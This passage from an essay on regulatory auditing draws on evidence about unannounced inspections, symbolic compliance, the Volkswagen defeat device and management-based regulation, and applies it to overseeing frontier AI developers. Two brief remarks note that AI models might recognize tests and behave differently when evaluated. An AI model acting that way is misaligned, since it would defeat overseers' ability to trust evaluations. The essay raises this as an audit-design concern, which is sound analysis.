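The evidence is strongest for promptly publicizing a specific, serious violation at a named company. This improved compliance in both the American cutoff study and the Chinese randomized trial, despite the countries' very different political systems. In both studies, the people who made publicity damaging to companies were well placed to do so, as unionized workers or officials with the power to inspect. The evidence for publishing grades for ordinary consumers is much weaker. The one randomized trial found no health benefit, and re-examination did not support the famous result from Los Angeles.

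The American result depended partly on many similar companies being close enough to take warning. Frontier AI developers have few peers, so a public finding about one of them would deter fewer companies. The developers' employees may be a better audience. Engineers whom several competitors want to hire can more safely object or leave, which gives them some of the bargaining power that unions gave workers near the publicized factories. They could use that power only if the published summary was specific enough for them to see what their employer had done wrong.

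## Announced and unannounced checks

Penalties and publicity depend on what an auditor sees, which a company may be able to change if it knows the date of the visit. Advance notice matters only if the company can change its conduct quickly and then change it back. A restaurant that expects an inspector on Tuesday can clean its kitchen on Monday and stop cleaning on Wednesday. A factory can pause a dirty furnace for a day. But a factory that has to rebuild part of its plant to meet a standard can't do that for one afternoon, and would save little by undoing the work afterwards.

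If compliance costs a business k a day, and switching to compliance and back costs F each time, then complying only for n announced one-day visits a year costs n × (k + F), while complying all year costs 365 × k. A restaurant that pays $100 a day for proper cleaning, and can start or stop at no cost, would spend $200 to clean only for two announced visits, compared with $36,500 to clean all year. If starting and stopping cost $20,000 each time, cleaning only for the two visits would cost $40,200, so cleaning every day would be cheaper.

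### Air monitors that run one day in six

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses monitors operated by state and local agencies to judge whether a county's air is clean enough. Many of these monitors collect particles on a filter that a technician has to fetch. To save money, the EPA let hundreds of sites run only one day in six, on dates it published a year ahead.

*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite readings to measure the air on the five days between monitored days. In the areas around 1,193 monitoring sites between 2001 and 2013, particle pollution was 1.6 percent higher on unmonitored days, which is about the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. The gap exceeded 7 percent when a county's readings in the previous month had been above the annual limit, and it was close to zero when the air had recently been clean.

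There was no gap around sites that ran every day, or around monitors that followed the six-day schedule but measured pollutants with no legal limit. When sites closed, the gap disappeared because pollution rose on the days that had been monitored. This suggests that somebody had been reducing pollution on those days rather than shifting it to other days.

Zou doubts that factories coordinated this by themselves, since they rarely have access to the previous month's readings. Local governments do have access, and they lose federal highway money if their air stays too dirty. These governments were 10 percent more likely to issue advisories asking residents to drive less and save energy on monitored days than on other days. Large gaps were also more common in counties with many makers of wood products. These plants use only about 60 percent of their capacity, so they can easily move work from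 one day to another. Power plants pollute more but often run around the clock, and large gaps were not notably more common in counties with many utility workers.

The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) found similar gaps in data from 2014 to 2020. Fine-particle pollution was about 9 percent higher when sites on a one-day-in-three schedule were off, and 4 percent higher when daily sites were off. Results for one-day-in-six sites were inconclusive. Both studies found that some monitors miss dirty days, but they differ on which schedule has the problem, since Zou found no significant average gap at one-day-in-three sites. The inspector general's pollution measure was less independent of the monitors than Zou's because it came from a model that combined satellite data with monitor readings.

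The inspector general also examined sites one by one and found that air was worse on average during off days at 36 percent of the intermittent sites and 4 percent of the daily ones, although it was better at some sites. Of the 173 sites with worse air, 31 met the legal standard but would have breached it if their readings had included the gap. The inspector general did not accuse any particular site of cheating. The EPA's air office said its own analyses did not support the findings, but it did not share those analyses.

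The EPA nevertheless agreed to stop publishing the schedule, and now gives it only to the agencies and laboratories that need it. That should make it harder for factories to time their activity around the schedule, but it does less to stop local governments from doing so, because their own agencies still know the dates.

### Hospitals with inspectors in the building

The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, inspects them without warning every 18 to 36 months. The inspections take a week, according to AcademyHealth, and a hospital that loses its accreditation may have to close. *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) covered Medicare patients at 1,984 hospitals. Of those admitted during an inspection week, 7.03 percent died within 30 days, compared with 7.21 percent of those admitted in the three weeks before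 or after. Adjusting for differences between patients reduced the gap to 0.12 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.22). At major teaching hospitals, the death rate was 5.93 percent for inspection weeks and 6.41 percent for the other weeks, and the adjusted gap was 0.38 points (confidence interval 0.03 to 0.74).

Both intervals come close to zero, so the benefit may be very small. But when Barnett and colleagues randomly shuffled the inspection dates 1,000 times, the real drop was larger than 99.5 percent of the changes calculated from the shuffled dates. Healthier patients probably don't explain the drop, because hospitals did not choose the inspection week and the patients' recorded characteristics were similar to those in other weeks.

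Nobody knows what the staff did differently. Rates of one common hospital infection and of several other safety problems did not change significantly, even though inspectors pay close attention to safety. The researchers suggest that staff became more careful in general, Miller reports in *Under Scrutiny*. Barnett told CBS News that it was hard to connect the result to any specific behavior. Staff may still have followed safety rules more closely, since some of the problems are rare and the study could have missed small improvements. *The Rheumatologist* gives the example of checking prescriptions before patients go home, which might prevent deaths without affecting infections. The comparison would also exaggerate the benefit if exhausted staff gave worse care than usual in the weeks after an inspection.

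Care seems to have changed during these inspections even though they were unannounced, presumably because word spreads quickly once inspectors arrive. Staff can still take extra care during a surprise visit, even if the hospital couldn't prepare for it.

### The Danish trial

*Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys* (Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues, 2017) tested the effect of notice at 23 Danish public hospitals. Each hospital received a date for a meeting between its managers and the inspectors, and expected the inspection in the two days before that meeting. The inspectors came when expected at 11 randomly chosen hospitals and about three months early at the other 12.

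The inspectors rated each hospital on 113 indicators. They found full compliance in 96.0 percent of ratings at the hospitals inspected without notice and 96.5 percent at the others. The estimated difference was 0.6 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 2.5 points lower compliance without notice to 1.3 points higher.

The trial was less precise than its 16,202 ratings suggest, because ratings from the same hospital tend to resemble each other. With m ratings per hospital and a correlation of ρ between them, the ratings carry about as much information as

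total ratings / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. Ehlers and colleagues had planned for a correlation of 0.01, which would have made their ratings worth about 2,000 independent ones. The actual correlation was 0.11, which made them worth only about 200. The result rules out the 5-point difference that the trial was designed to detect, but surprise visits could still have found about 70 percent more non-compliance than announced ones (6.0 percent of ratings instead of 3.5).

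The hospitals also had little reason to prepare. Ehlers and colleagues had agreed not to publish the results or let them affect accreditation, and Danish doctors were already complaining about how long preparation took. Some indicators concerned how a hospital was organized, which managers can't easily change for a two-day visit. But an earlier Australian pilot, which Ehlers and colleagues describe, suggested that more organizations would fall short of the accreditation threshold if inspectors gave little notice.

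The Danish result is compatible with the American one. Barnett and colleagues compared care with and without inspectors present, whereas the Danish inspectors visited both groups and only the warning differed. If staff become more careful as soon as inspectors arrive, both groups will look equally good. The American study also measured deaths, which fell by less than 2 percent on average. A change of that size in the Danish ratings would have been far too small for the trial to detect.

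### Unannounced but predictable

An auditee can often guess roughly when an unannounced inspection will come. US nursing homes must be inspected at least every 15 months, and *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* (Gandhi, Olenski and Shi, 2026) found that 74 percent of inspections took place 40 to 60 weeks after the previous one. Payroll and patient records show that the homes put less effort into care once an inspection and its follow-up visits were over, then gradually more as the next inspection approached. Patients' chances of surviving the next four weeks followed the same pattern. A change in the kind of patients is unlikely to explain this, because their health on admission did not follow the pattern.

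Gandhi and colleagues then simulated inspections that were just as frequent but equally likely in any week. They estimate that the threat of inspection currently saves 886 lives a year, and that unpredictable timing would save 10 percent more, the same gain as 10 percent more inspections. In their data, effort rises steeply when the risk of inspection goes from nothing to a little, then levels off. A small risk every week therefore produces more effort than a large risk concentrated in a few months.

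The drawback is that some homes would go a long time without a visit. According to the model, regulators would have 2.7 percent less information about the quality of care in an average week. That seems a small loss, but no regulator has yet tested the change.

### Alternatives to surprise

Continuous monitoring removes the unwatched days. For fine particles it is now also cheaper, at about $22,000 a year per monitor compared with $41,000 for a filter-based monitor, according to the inspector general. It works best when the harm is easy to measure automatically and the auditee doesn't control the equipment.

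The second condition often fails. In September 2013, officials closed lanes leading to the George Washington Bridge near New York, causing severe traffic jams. A pollution monitor in nearby Jersey City stopped recording for 13 days. The EPA blamed an equipment malfunction. But *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) found that over several years the same monitor was 33 percent less likely to record data on days when the city had issued a pollution alert. The study looked for similar patterns at more than 1,300 monitors and found clusters in 14 metropolitan areas. EPA officials suggested that agencies might have been doing maintenance to prepare for the pollution. Mu and colleagues reply that this would have made the monitors miss the peaks.

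Giving outside firms control of the equipment may not be enough either. China transferred its monitoring stations from local governments to outside firms selected by the central government. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026) found in *Strategic Capture of Monitors* that local governments then began buying more from the firms that monitored them. After such purchases, reported fine-particle pollution fell by 6 percent while satellite measures did not change, according to slides for the paper.

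A rule that treats missing data as the worst case penalizes operators for switching off a monitor. The EPA usually lets a monitor miss up to a quarter of its required readings and ignores the gaps. Suppose a site must average no more than 9 units over 90 days, and pollution is 8 units on 70 days and 16 on the other 20. The true average is 9.8, a breach. If the operator switches the monitor off on the 20 worst days, the recorded average is 8 and the site passes. EPA rules in some cases allow gaps to be filled with the highest recorded value, but that value is also 8 here, so the site would still pass. If the regulator counts every missing day as 20 units, the average becomes 10.7 and the site fails.

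The penalty value must therefore come from outside the auditee's own records and should allow for genuine breakdowns. In this example, a site with a steady reading of 8 could lose seven days and still pass. Where other monitors are nearby, a regulator can estimate the missing values instead. Mu and colleagues could do this for 39 percent of the gaps in fine-particle data.

An auditor can announce a visit months ahead and still keep some surprise by revealing only on arrival which randomly chosen past days it will examine. The chance of finding a false record depends much more on the number of records sampled than on their share of the total. In a 2024 audit of the San Francisco Bay Area's air agency, the EPA examined about 20 data points, while the air agency submits roughly 446,000 on fine particles alone over three years. If 1 percent of the entries were false, 20 random picks would have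 an 18 percent chance of including at least one, and 300 would have a 95 percent chance. This method depends on records that the auditee makes at the time and can't alter later, and it misses anything nobody recorded.

### When surprise is worth its cost

Unannounced checks also have drawbacks. Auditors may arrive when the people they need are away, and an air agency needs notice to set up a filter. But the Danish inspectors reported no extra inconvenience, and hospital staff reacted well, so these drawbacks may be small where the auditor mainly needs to watch routine work.

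Unannounced checks are worth the trouble when the auditee can change the relevant conduct within the notice period, has a strong reason to do so, and keeps no reliable record of what it did on other days. The auditor also has to see that conduct before word spreads. The unannounced backchecks in Gujarat met this last condition well, because a plant can't redesign its chimney filters while someone is taking a sample. It is harder to observe how carefully nurses work, because they can take more care as soon as an inspector arrives, so payroll or patient records may be more informative than the visit.

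Managers at a frontier AI developer could tighten access to a model or assign more people to review safety alerts for a week and then reverse the change, but they could not retrain a large model or rebuild a data center in that time. Computer systems can log access and alerts automatically, so random checks of tamper-resistant logs, with unexplained gaps counting against the developer, would probably achieve most of what surprise visits could, at a lower cost. Unannounced visits would still be useful for things the logs don't record, such as whether guards check badges. Neither method solves the problem of models that recognize tests and may behave differently even when the company had no warning.

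## Measurable targets and compliance on paper

A surprise audit is of little use if the auditor can't tell compliance from a breach, and that depends largely on how the standard is worded. The US limit for Volkswagen's diesel cars around 2010 was 0.07 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile. Two engineers with the right equipment could each test a car against that limit and should get nearly the same result. If the rule had only required carmakers to have a process for managing emissions, an auditor could have confirmed that the process existed without learning how much the cars emitted.

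### What makes a target auditable

An auditable target sets a threshold for a specific quantity. Two auditors must be able to measure that quantity and get the same result, and it must have a known link to the harm the rule is meant to prevent. "Keep emissions as low as practicable" has no threshold, so a company and its auditor can keep arguing about whether a plant complies. A rule that safety manuals must have at least 200 pages has a threshold and is easy to check, but longer manuals don't prevent accidents.

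Repeatability matters most close to the threshold. Suppose a chimney emits 95 units against a limit of 100, and auditors' readings scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 10. If two auditors each take one reading, there is a 43 percent chance that they will disagree about whether the plant complies. If better equipment cuts the standard deviation to 2, that chance falls to about 1 percent. An agency can also test the repeatability of human judgment by sending pairs of inspectors to score the same sites, as King County did with restaurants.

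A vague standard weakens several factors in the deterrence inequality. The auditor is less likely to recognize a breach (d), can more easily excuse one to please a client (t), and gives the regulator a finding that is hard to defend in court (s). Auditors then tend to report what they can prove. In the Indonesian villages Olken studied, they could prove that receipts were missing but seldom that anyone had stolen money.

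Regulators still use process requirements because for many dangers nobody knows what numerical limit to set, or the right precautions differ between companies. These are the usual reasons for letting firms write their own risk plans. But some process requirements are easier to audit than others. A company can meet a requirement to have an emergency shutdown procedure just by writing a document. If the rule instead requires shutting down the pump within 60 seconds, in a drill on a date the auditor picks, the company needs staff who can do it.

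### How paperwork separates from practice

Symbolic compliance means adopting the documents and procedures an auditor looks for without changing the underlying practice. The idea comes from sociology. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) asked why organizations have elaborate departments, policies and procedures when researchers kept finding that daily work did not follow them. They argued that an organization gains legitimacy, and with it money and support, by having the structures society considers proper, whether or not these help with the work.

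General rules often fit particular cases badly, so an organization that followed them strictly would work less well. Meyer and Rowan argued that many organizations solve this problem by keeping the official structure but letting the work go on separately from it, which they called decoupling. Managers leave the work to professionals and inspect it only lightly. They also define goals by activity instead of results, so a hospital's task becomes treating patients rather than curing them, and data on how well the work succeeds tend to disappear.

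Meyer and Rowan expected symbolic compliance mostly where outsiders have trouble judging the output, as with schools and research units. A company whose customers can easily test its product can't rely on appearances for long. If Meyer and Rowan are right, symbolic compliance will be worst where auditors lack good measurements.

Decoupling does not require anyone to lie. Meyer and Rowan thought that the people involved usually act in good faith and make things work informally, and they took no position on whether decoupled organizations are worse for society. Accrediting agencies and boards also help maintain decoupling by accepting credentials at face value. So an independent auditor can truthfully report that a company has the required procedure even though nobody there uses it. The reforms that reduced false reports in Gujarat would not help, because the report is true.

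In *The Audit Society*, the accounting scholar Michael Power (1999) extended the argument to auditing itself. He traced the spread of audits to political demands for accountability, and argued that audits gave internal control systems a new public role and led organizations to make their performance auditable. He also argued that audits impose their own values and can damage the work they are supposed to check. In *Cris Shore and Susan Wright discuss their book, Audit Culture*, Shore and Wright (2026) describe this from their own experience in British universities. Staff had to produce paper trails, records and minutes for auditors, and the focus on what auditors measured, such as efficiency savings, took time away from teaching, research and looking after students.

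Measuring only some safety work could increase harm. Suppose a factory splits 100 hours of safety work a week equally between two hazards. An hour spent on the first prevents one unit of harm, and an hour spent on the second prevents two, so the factory prevents 150 units. If an auditor starts measuring only the hours spent on the first hazard, and managers move 30 hours to it, the audited figure rises by 60 percent, but the factory prevents only 120 units.

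These accounts explain how audits go wrong but are weaker evidence of how often they do. *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (Power, 2024) discusses criticisms that the original book concentrated on Britain, chose its cases selectively and did not explain the mechanism. Troupin (2010) lists complaints about public-sector audits, including that they create an illusion of performance and lead managers to neglect whatever auditors don't check, but concedes that these complaints may lack empirical support.

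### ISO 14001 on paper and in use

Researchers have been able to use ISO 14001, the environmental standard on which Responsible Care modeled its certification, to test for decoupling because it does not require particular environmental results. According to *ISO 14001 revision*, by the certification company DNV, one aim of the latest update was to clarify existing requirements and limit new ones. The new edition (ISO, 2026) still contains no specific criteria for environmental performance. Two factories in the same business can therefore have very different emissions and both deserve their certificates.

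Research on whether certified firms pollute less has given mixed results. In *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms Environmental Performance*, Nemati, Zheng and Hu list several studies that found no relationship. They suggest that some heavy polluters certify to reduce public pressure and attract fewer inspections. If heavy polluters are more likely to certify, comparing certified firms with uncertified ones can hide a real benefit.

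Another possibility is that some firms use the system and others only keep it on file. Aravind and Christmann (2011) compared uncertified facilities with certified ones that had implemented ISO 14001 well or badly. The good implementers had better environmental performance than the uncertified facilities. Neither the poor implementers nor certified facilities as a whole differed significantly from the uncertified ones. According to Ferron Vilchez (2016), the poor implementers were those that had put little time or money into maintaining and updating their systems.

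This pattern could explain some of the disappointing averages in studies of certification. If 30 percent of certified plants use the system and cut their pollution by 20 percent, while the rest change nothing, the average reduction is only 6 percent, which a small study could easily miss. But companies choose how seriously to implement a standard, just as they choose whether to certify, so comparing plants that use the system with those that don't does not prove that better implementation would reduce pollution at the rest.

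Olivier Boiral's case studies, published in 2007, describe decoupling inside certified Canadian plants. Much of the activity around the standard was ceremonial, and the system that the plants showed to auditors had little connection with employees' daily work. We can't learn from case studies like these how common the problem is, but they make it more plausible that the poor implementers in the statistical study really were complying only on paper.

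Whether a firm goes beyond paperwork seems to depend on who monitors it. Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, studied ISO-certified firms in China and found that they chose their level of compliance strategically, even though the certificate looked the same in every case. Compliance varied with what customers wanted, how closely customers monitored the firms, what penalties the firms expected from customers, and the firms' own capabilities.

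Short and Toffel found something similar for promises to a regulator in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010). They studied US industrial facilities subject to the federal Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had promised to find and correct their own violations. Facilities were more likely to keep the promise if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and less likely if they had made it under an explicit threat of sanctions or had a history of poor compliance.

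The first two results are compatible because a company facing a specific threat can make a promise just to end the threat, whereas regular surveillance continues after the promise. The third is discouraging because the companies with the worst records are the ones a regulator most wants to change. None of these comparisons used random assignment, so selection may explain part of the differences.

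### Volkswagen's two sets of emissions

A precise limit can also produce compliance on paper if the company can predict how it will be tested. In the standard US emissions test, a car's wheels turn on rollers in a laboratory while the driver follows a published sequence of speeds. Volkswagen installed software that recognized these conditions. The EPA explained in its September 2015 notice of violation that the software detected a test from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. The emission controls worked fully during a test, but in normal driving the software reduced their effectiveness, and emissions of nitrogen oxides rose to as much as 40 times the legal limit.

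The researchers uncovered the discrepancy without looking for fraud. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit research group, wanted Europe to adopt limits at least as strict as the American ones. According to CarAdvice's *How a university team revealed Volkswagen’s emissions testing defeat device in 2014*, the ICCT commissioned road tests of diesel cars in the United States to support its case. Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna (2014), engineers at West Virginia University, fitted portable measuring equipment to three cars and drove them on various routes in California. They also drove one of the cars nearly 4,000 kilometers, mostly on highways, between California and Washington State.

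On the road, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times as much nitrogen oxides as the limit allowed, and the other 5 to 20 times as much, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). West Virginia Public Broadcasting's *WVU Researchers Help Bust Volkswagen for Pollution Violations* reports that the third car, a BMW, passed. The BMW served as a control, because if all three cars had failed, Volkswagen could have blamed the equipment or argued that no diesel car could meet the limit on a real road.

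California's air regulator also tested two of the three cars on rollers in its laboratory, according to ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S*. Comparing the two kinds of test is more informative than either one alone, because a car that fails on the road may just have a broken part, but that should usually affect the laboratory result too. The university's engineers later used both kinds of test on five Fiat Chrysler vehicles (WVU Today's *WVU emissions researchers help address automotive industry and regulatory challenges* (2017)).

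Chance played a large part in the discovery. The engineers had trouble finding suitable cars and, according to WVU Magazine's *Double Exposure* (2016), got them in Los Angeles from two rental agencies and a private owner. Getting the cars this way had an advantage, since a manufacturer that supplies its own test cars can prepare them. Slides by Thiruvengadam (2019) give the proposed budget as about $194,000 and the actual award as about $69,000. With that award, the engineers tested three cars and found what official tests had missed since the 2009 models.

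The university had no power to make Volkswagen explain the results. According to Thiruvengadam, California's regulator pursued the matter. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions for more than a year, and admitted the truth only after regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation. Independent measurement can expose gaming, but someone with authority may still have to act on the results.

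Cheating through software is cheap because a company writes the code once and copies it. Suppose making 500,000 cars comply would cost a carmaker $300 per car, or $150 million in total, while software to fool the test would cost $5 million. Cheating would save $145 million. If exposure would cost $15 billion, cheating would stop being profitable on average once the chance of exposure reached about 1 percent. Even rare independent tests could therefore deter a company that knew about them but couldn't recognize them. Copying also makes auditing easier, because testing one or two cars can reveal a problem with every car that runs the same software.

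### Precise targets or vague ones

With a precise target, a company knows exactly what it has to achieve and, by implication, what it can neglect. A precise target can also distort the measurement itself, as in Gujarat, where auditors' readings bunched just below the legal limit. A vague target avoids some of this because there is no number to aim for. But a company can respond to a vague target by writing a policy, appointing a committee and keeping minutes, and an auditor who suspects that none of this affects the work has little basis for failing the company.

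Gaming a number is usually easier to expose than gaming a process requirement. An outsider can take another measurement, as the West Virginia engineers did, and show that the first one was misleading. A report that a company has an adequate process contains no prediction that an outsider could test like this. Where a quantity closely tracks the harm, a regulator should therefore set a numerical limit and focus on protecting the measurement. Where no such quantity exists, the next best choice is to require a process that somebody can observe in operation, like the pump drill.

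### Making a standard harder to game

Using several measures helps only if the same trick can't defeat all of them. In Volkswagen's case, the road test helped a lot because its conditions differed from those in the laboratory, whereas the software could have recognized a second laboratory test on rollers too. A company should also have to pass each measure separately. If a regulator averages three scores and requires 70, a company can score 30 on the measure that matters most and still pass by scoring 90 on the two easy ones.

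A regulator can make tests less predictable by publishing the limit and the range of conditions in which it applies, then choosing the exact conditions at random on the day. This is fairer than a secret standard because companies still know what they have to achieve. A week after its notice to Volkswagen, the EPA told all carmakers that it might test their cars in additional driving conditions, without disclosing which.

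Road tests are less repeatable than laboratory tests because traffic, hills and weather differ between trips. The European Union's road test initially allowed new diesel models to emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides, partly to account for measurement error. A test with that margin would still have caught Volkswagen's cars, but it misses smaller breaches. Hiding the test questions may not be enough for AI models, because a model might detect a test from the style of a question, even if nobody programmed it to look for one.

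Outcome checks measure the harm itself instead of relying on paperwork or a test. They work best when the evidence comes from records the auditee doesn't control, such as the workers' compensation data in the California inspection study or Zou's satellite readings. But outcomes have many causes. A city's air can get worse because of the weather or a new highway, so dirty air seldom proves that a particular carmaker cheated. Outcome checks are therefore better for discovering that a standard isn't working than for deciding which company to penalize.

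Interviews are the most direct way to find a procedure that nobody uses. An auditor can pick a recent safety alert, ask the person who handled it to explain what happened step by step, and compare the answer with the written procedure and the records. If the records show that a supervisor approved 400 alerts in four hours, or one every 36 seconds, the auditor should ask what the approvals involved.

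Staff may have rehearsed their answers or fear for their jobs, so the auditor should choose whom to interview and keep the answers confidential. Two auditors may also reach different conclusions from the same conversation. Meyer and Rowan observed that informal workarounds often keep an organization running, so a departure from the written procedure isn't always a failure. The auditor has to find out whether the workaround still serves the procedure's purpose, which takes much more knowledge of the work than checking for a signature.

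## Auditing a firm's own risk plan

When a regulator can't set a sensible limit, it can order companies to work out their own precautions and have somebody check them. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) compares this approach with two older kinds of rule. A technology standard prescribes equipment or steps, such as a particular way of pasteurizing juice. A performance standard sets a result, such as the most bacteria a bottle may contain, and leaves the method to the company. Management-based regulation requires a company to study its own risks, write a plan for controlling them and, in most cases, follow the plan. It does not require any particular result, although *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (The Regulatory Review, 2017) notes that people sometimes mislabel it "performance-based".

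Technology standards work best where companies are alike and their methods change slowly, because one prescription suits them all. Performance standards work only where the regulator can measure results cheaply. Coglianese and Lazer think the case for management-based regulation is strongest where neither condition holds. Laboratory tests can detect bacteria in meat, but the meat sometimes has to leave the plant before the results arrive. No laboratory test can show whether a company handles chemicals safely, and the accidents that would reveal a problem are rare. One US rule on chemical hazards covers more than 25,000 sites, from drug factories to public wastewater plants. The people who run such a site usually know more about how it could fail than an official who visits once a year.

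But a regulator that knows too little to write the precautions itself may also know too little to judge the company's plan, as Coglianese and Lazer acknowledge.

### The planning cycle and what an auditor can check

American producers of meat, fish and juice must use a planning system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP). An apple juice company, for example, begins with a hazard analysis, in which it draws a flow chart of every stage after the apples arrive and lists what could go wrong, such as bacteria on fruit that fell on the ground. Its plan then identifies the critical control points, the stages where it can remove or reduce a hazard. The pasteurizer is one, and the plan sets a minimum temperature for it.

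Staff then measure the temperature as often as the plan requires. If it falls too low, they hold back the juice, find the cause and prevent a repeat. They keep records of these steps that government inspectors can read. The company must also evaluate whether the plan works and revise it when necessary.

Two US rules on chemical accidents use a similar cycle. Process Safety Management, which OSHA adopted in 1992 to protect workers, requires companies to certify their operating procedures every year and arrange a compliance audit every three years. The EPA's Risk Management Program, from 1996, protects the public, and EPA officials can inspect without warning.

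At each step, an auditor can ask whether the company has the required item (existence), whether staff follow it (adherence), and whether following it would control the danger (adequacy).

| Step | Existence | Adherence | Adequacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Does a written analysis cover every stage? | Does it describe the equipment now in use? | Does it leave out a serious hazard? |
| Plan | Does each control point have a limit? | Do staff work from the current version? | Would staying within the limits keep people safe? |
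| Controls | Is the thermometer in place? | Do staff hold back juice when the temperature drops? | Does that temperature kill the bacteria? |
| Records | Are the logs complete? | Do they match what the auditor measures? | Would they reveal a dangerous failure? |
| Audit | Did the check happen on time? | Did the company fix what it found? | Could the checker recognize a bad plan? |
| Revision | Does the plan have a recent date? | Did the company update it after changes and incidents? | Did the update remove the cause? |

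An auditor can confirm that a plan exists in an afternoon with a checklist. Checking whether the company adheres to it requires observation, interviews and records that the company can't easily falsify. Judging whether the plan is adequate is hardest because the auditor has to notice what it omits. Suppose a plant has ten hazards and its plan covers nine. If staff follow the plan perfectly, the plant passes every check of adherence. But if the missing hazard would cause 60 percent of the expected illnesses, the plan can prevent at most 40 percent.

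The early years of HACCP in the United States show that an inspection agency can fall far short in judging whether firms' plans are adequate. The Department of Agriculture had inspectors at every meat and poultry plant it regulated, but they had trained for the older method of inspecting carcasses by sight and smell. Coglianese and Lazer report that these inspectors could judge whether a plant was following its plan but not whether the plan was any good. Officials in the two largest inspection offices thought they would need up to five more years to review every plan. When the department examined 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations at 44. In 42 of those, the hazard analysis was incomplete.

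The 47 plants were less than 1 percent of the total, and if the department chose them because it suspected trouble, the others may have been better. Even so, inspectors had been at these plants all along.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates fish and juice, had far fewer inspectors. It visited fish processors once a year and usually examined one product line. About half the time that line was not running, so the inspector could only read the paperwork. Three years after the rule took effect, most fish processors still had plans that violated it.

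The FDA's *Juice HACCP Regulator Training* teaches a better method, in which inspectors do their own hazard analysis as well as review the company's. If they finish their own list of hazards before reading the company's, they can compare the two and find omissions. Inspectors who start from the company's list are more likely to check only what is on it. The method still depends on inspectors knowing how juice can make people ill.

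### Planning laws and toxic releases

The largest test of planning alone comes from pollution regulation. In the early 1990s, 14 US states began requiring factories to plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals. In Massachusetts, a factory had to trace its chemicals through the site, evaluate alternatives, and get a state-authorized planner to certify the plan. The factory did not have to carry out the plan, and the public could not see it.

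Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, compared changes in toxic releases at plants that these laws required to plan with changes at plants elsewhere, using data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants. Releases fell more at the plants that had to plan, which were also more likely to change their production to create less pollution in the first place. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, put the extra reduction at nearly 60,000 pounds compared with similar facilities.

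This is better evidence than a comparison of certified and uncertified firms, because the plants had not volunteered. But the states chose to pass the laws, and states more concerned about toxic chemicals may also inspect more often or have more active environmental groups.

The release figures may also mislead because plants reported their own releases, and had to report a chemical only if they used more than a threshold amount. Suppose the threshold is 10,000 pounds, and a plant cuts its use from 11,000 pounds to 9,900 and its releases from 1,000 to 900. It stops reporting, so recorded releases fall by 1,000 pounds although actual releases fell by only 100. Stavins and Miller (2004) report in *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure* that this effect could account for up to 40 percent of the recorded decline in Massachusetts. It could also exaggerate the difference between states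 if planning laws gave plants an extra reason to get below the threshold. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* argues that closer monitoring could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify them.

Massachusetts credited its planning law with at least part of an 87 percent fall in toxic emissions during the 1990s. Coglianese and Lazer note that many other New England states also had better-than-average declines without a comparable program, so the fall in Massachusetts greatly overstates the effect of planning.

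Gains from planning may also fade. If a factory finds eight cheap improvements while writing its first plan and only one while writing its second, a law that keeps requiring plans will soon produce mostly paperwork. But some participants at the conference Coglianese and Nash describe thought the biggest gains might come late, because a company can often apply what it learned only when designing its next product or production line.

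### Illnesses and accidents

The share of chicken carcasses contaminated with salmonella fell by 56 percent between 1995 and 2000, as HACCP was introduced, and a model estimated that the program prevented at least 190,000 illnesses in 2000, according to the industry newsletter NCC Washington Report (2012). In government tests of various kinds of meat, salmonella became 10 to 60 percent less common. But these are before-and-after comparisons, and the Department of Agriculture combined the planning rule with limits on salmonella and *E. coli*. Some of the improvement may have come from those limits, which are an ordinary performance standard.

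Juice provides a better comparison. Minor and Parrett (2017) used a difference-in-differences design with data from 1998 to 2008 and estimated that the juice rule prevented between 462 and 508 illnesses a year. That narrow range probably understates the uncertainty. Vojdani et al. (2008) counted 21 reported juice outbreaks between 1995 and 2005, about two a year, so a single large outbreak could change the estimate a lot. The FDA also issued the rule in response to outbreaks, and if those years were unusually bad, illnesses would probably have declined even without it.

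The juice rule also requires producers to reduce dangerous bacteria by a factor of 100,000, and an inspector can check whether a process achieves that. The result therefore supports plans backed by a measurable standard, but we can't tell how well the plans would have worked without one.

Evidence on chemical accidents is weaker. Damage claims in the chemical industry fell by 40 percent between 1987 and 1997, but OSHA's rule came halfway through that period and the EPA's near the end. A later analysis by Paul Kleindorfer of nearly 2,000 accidents at more than 15,000 facilities found that economic conditions, regulation and the surrounding community all influenced accident rates, but it did not isolate the effect of requiring a plan. One participant at the conference estimated that paperwork for the EPA's rule took close to 100,000 hours of managers' time a year and cost tens of millions of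 dollars.

Studies of management programs that regulation doesn't require have found small or no effects. In a survey of 3,200 factories, those that had adopted an environmental management system because a customer insisted reported more progress on energy use, recycling and spills than factories without one, but there was no significant difference in other areas. Members of a voluntary EPA program for metal finishers cut their pollution, but much of the reduction came before the program began in 1998. Bennear and Coglianese, in *Flexible Environmental Regulation*, describe the gains from flexible regulation in general as "marginal and at times only potential".

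### Safety cases

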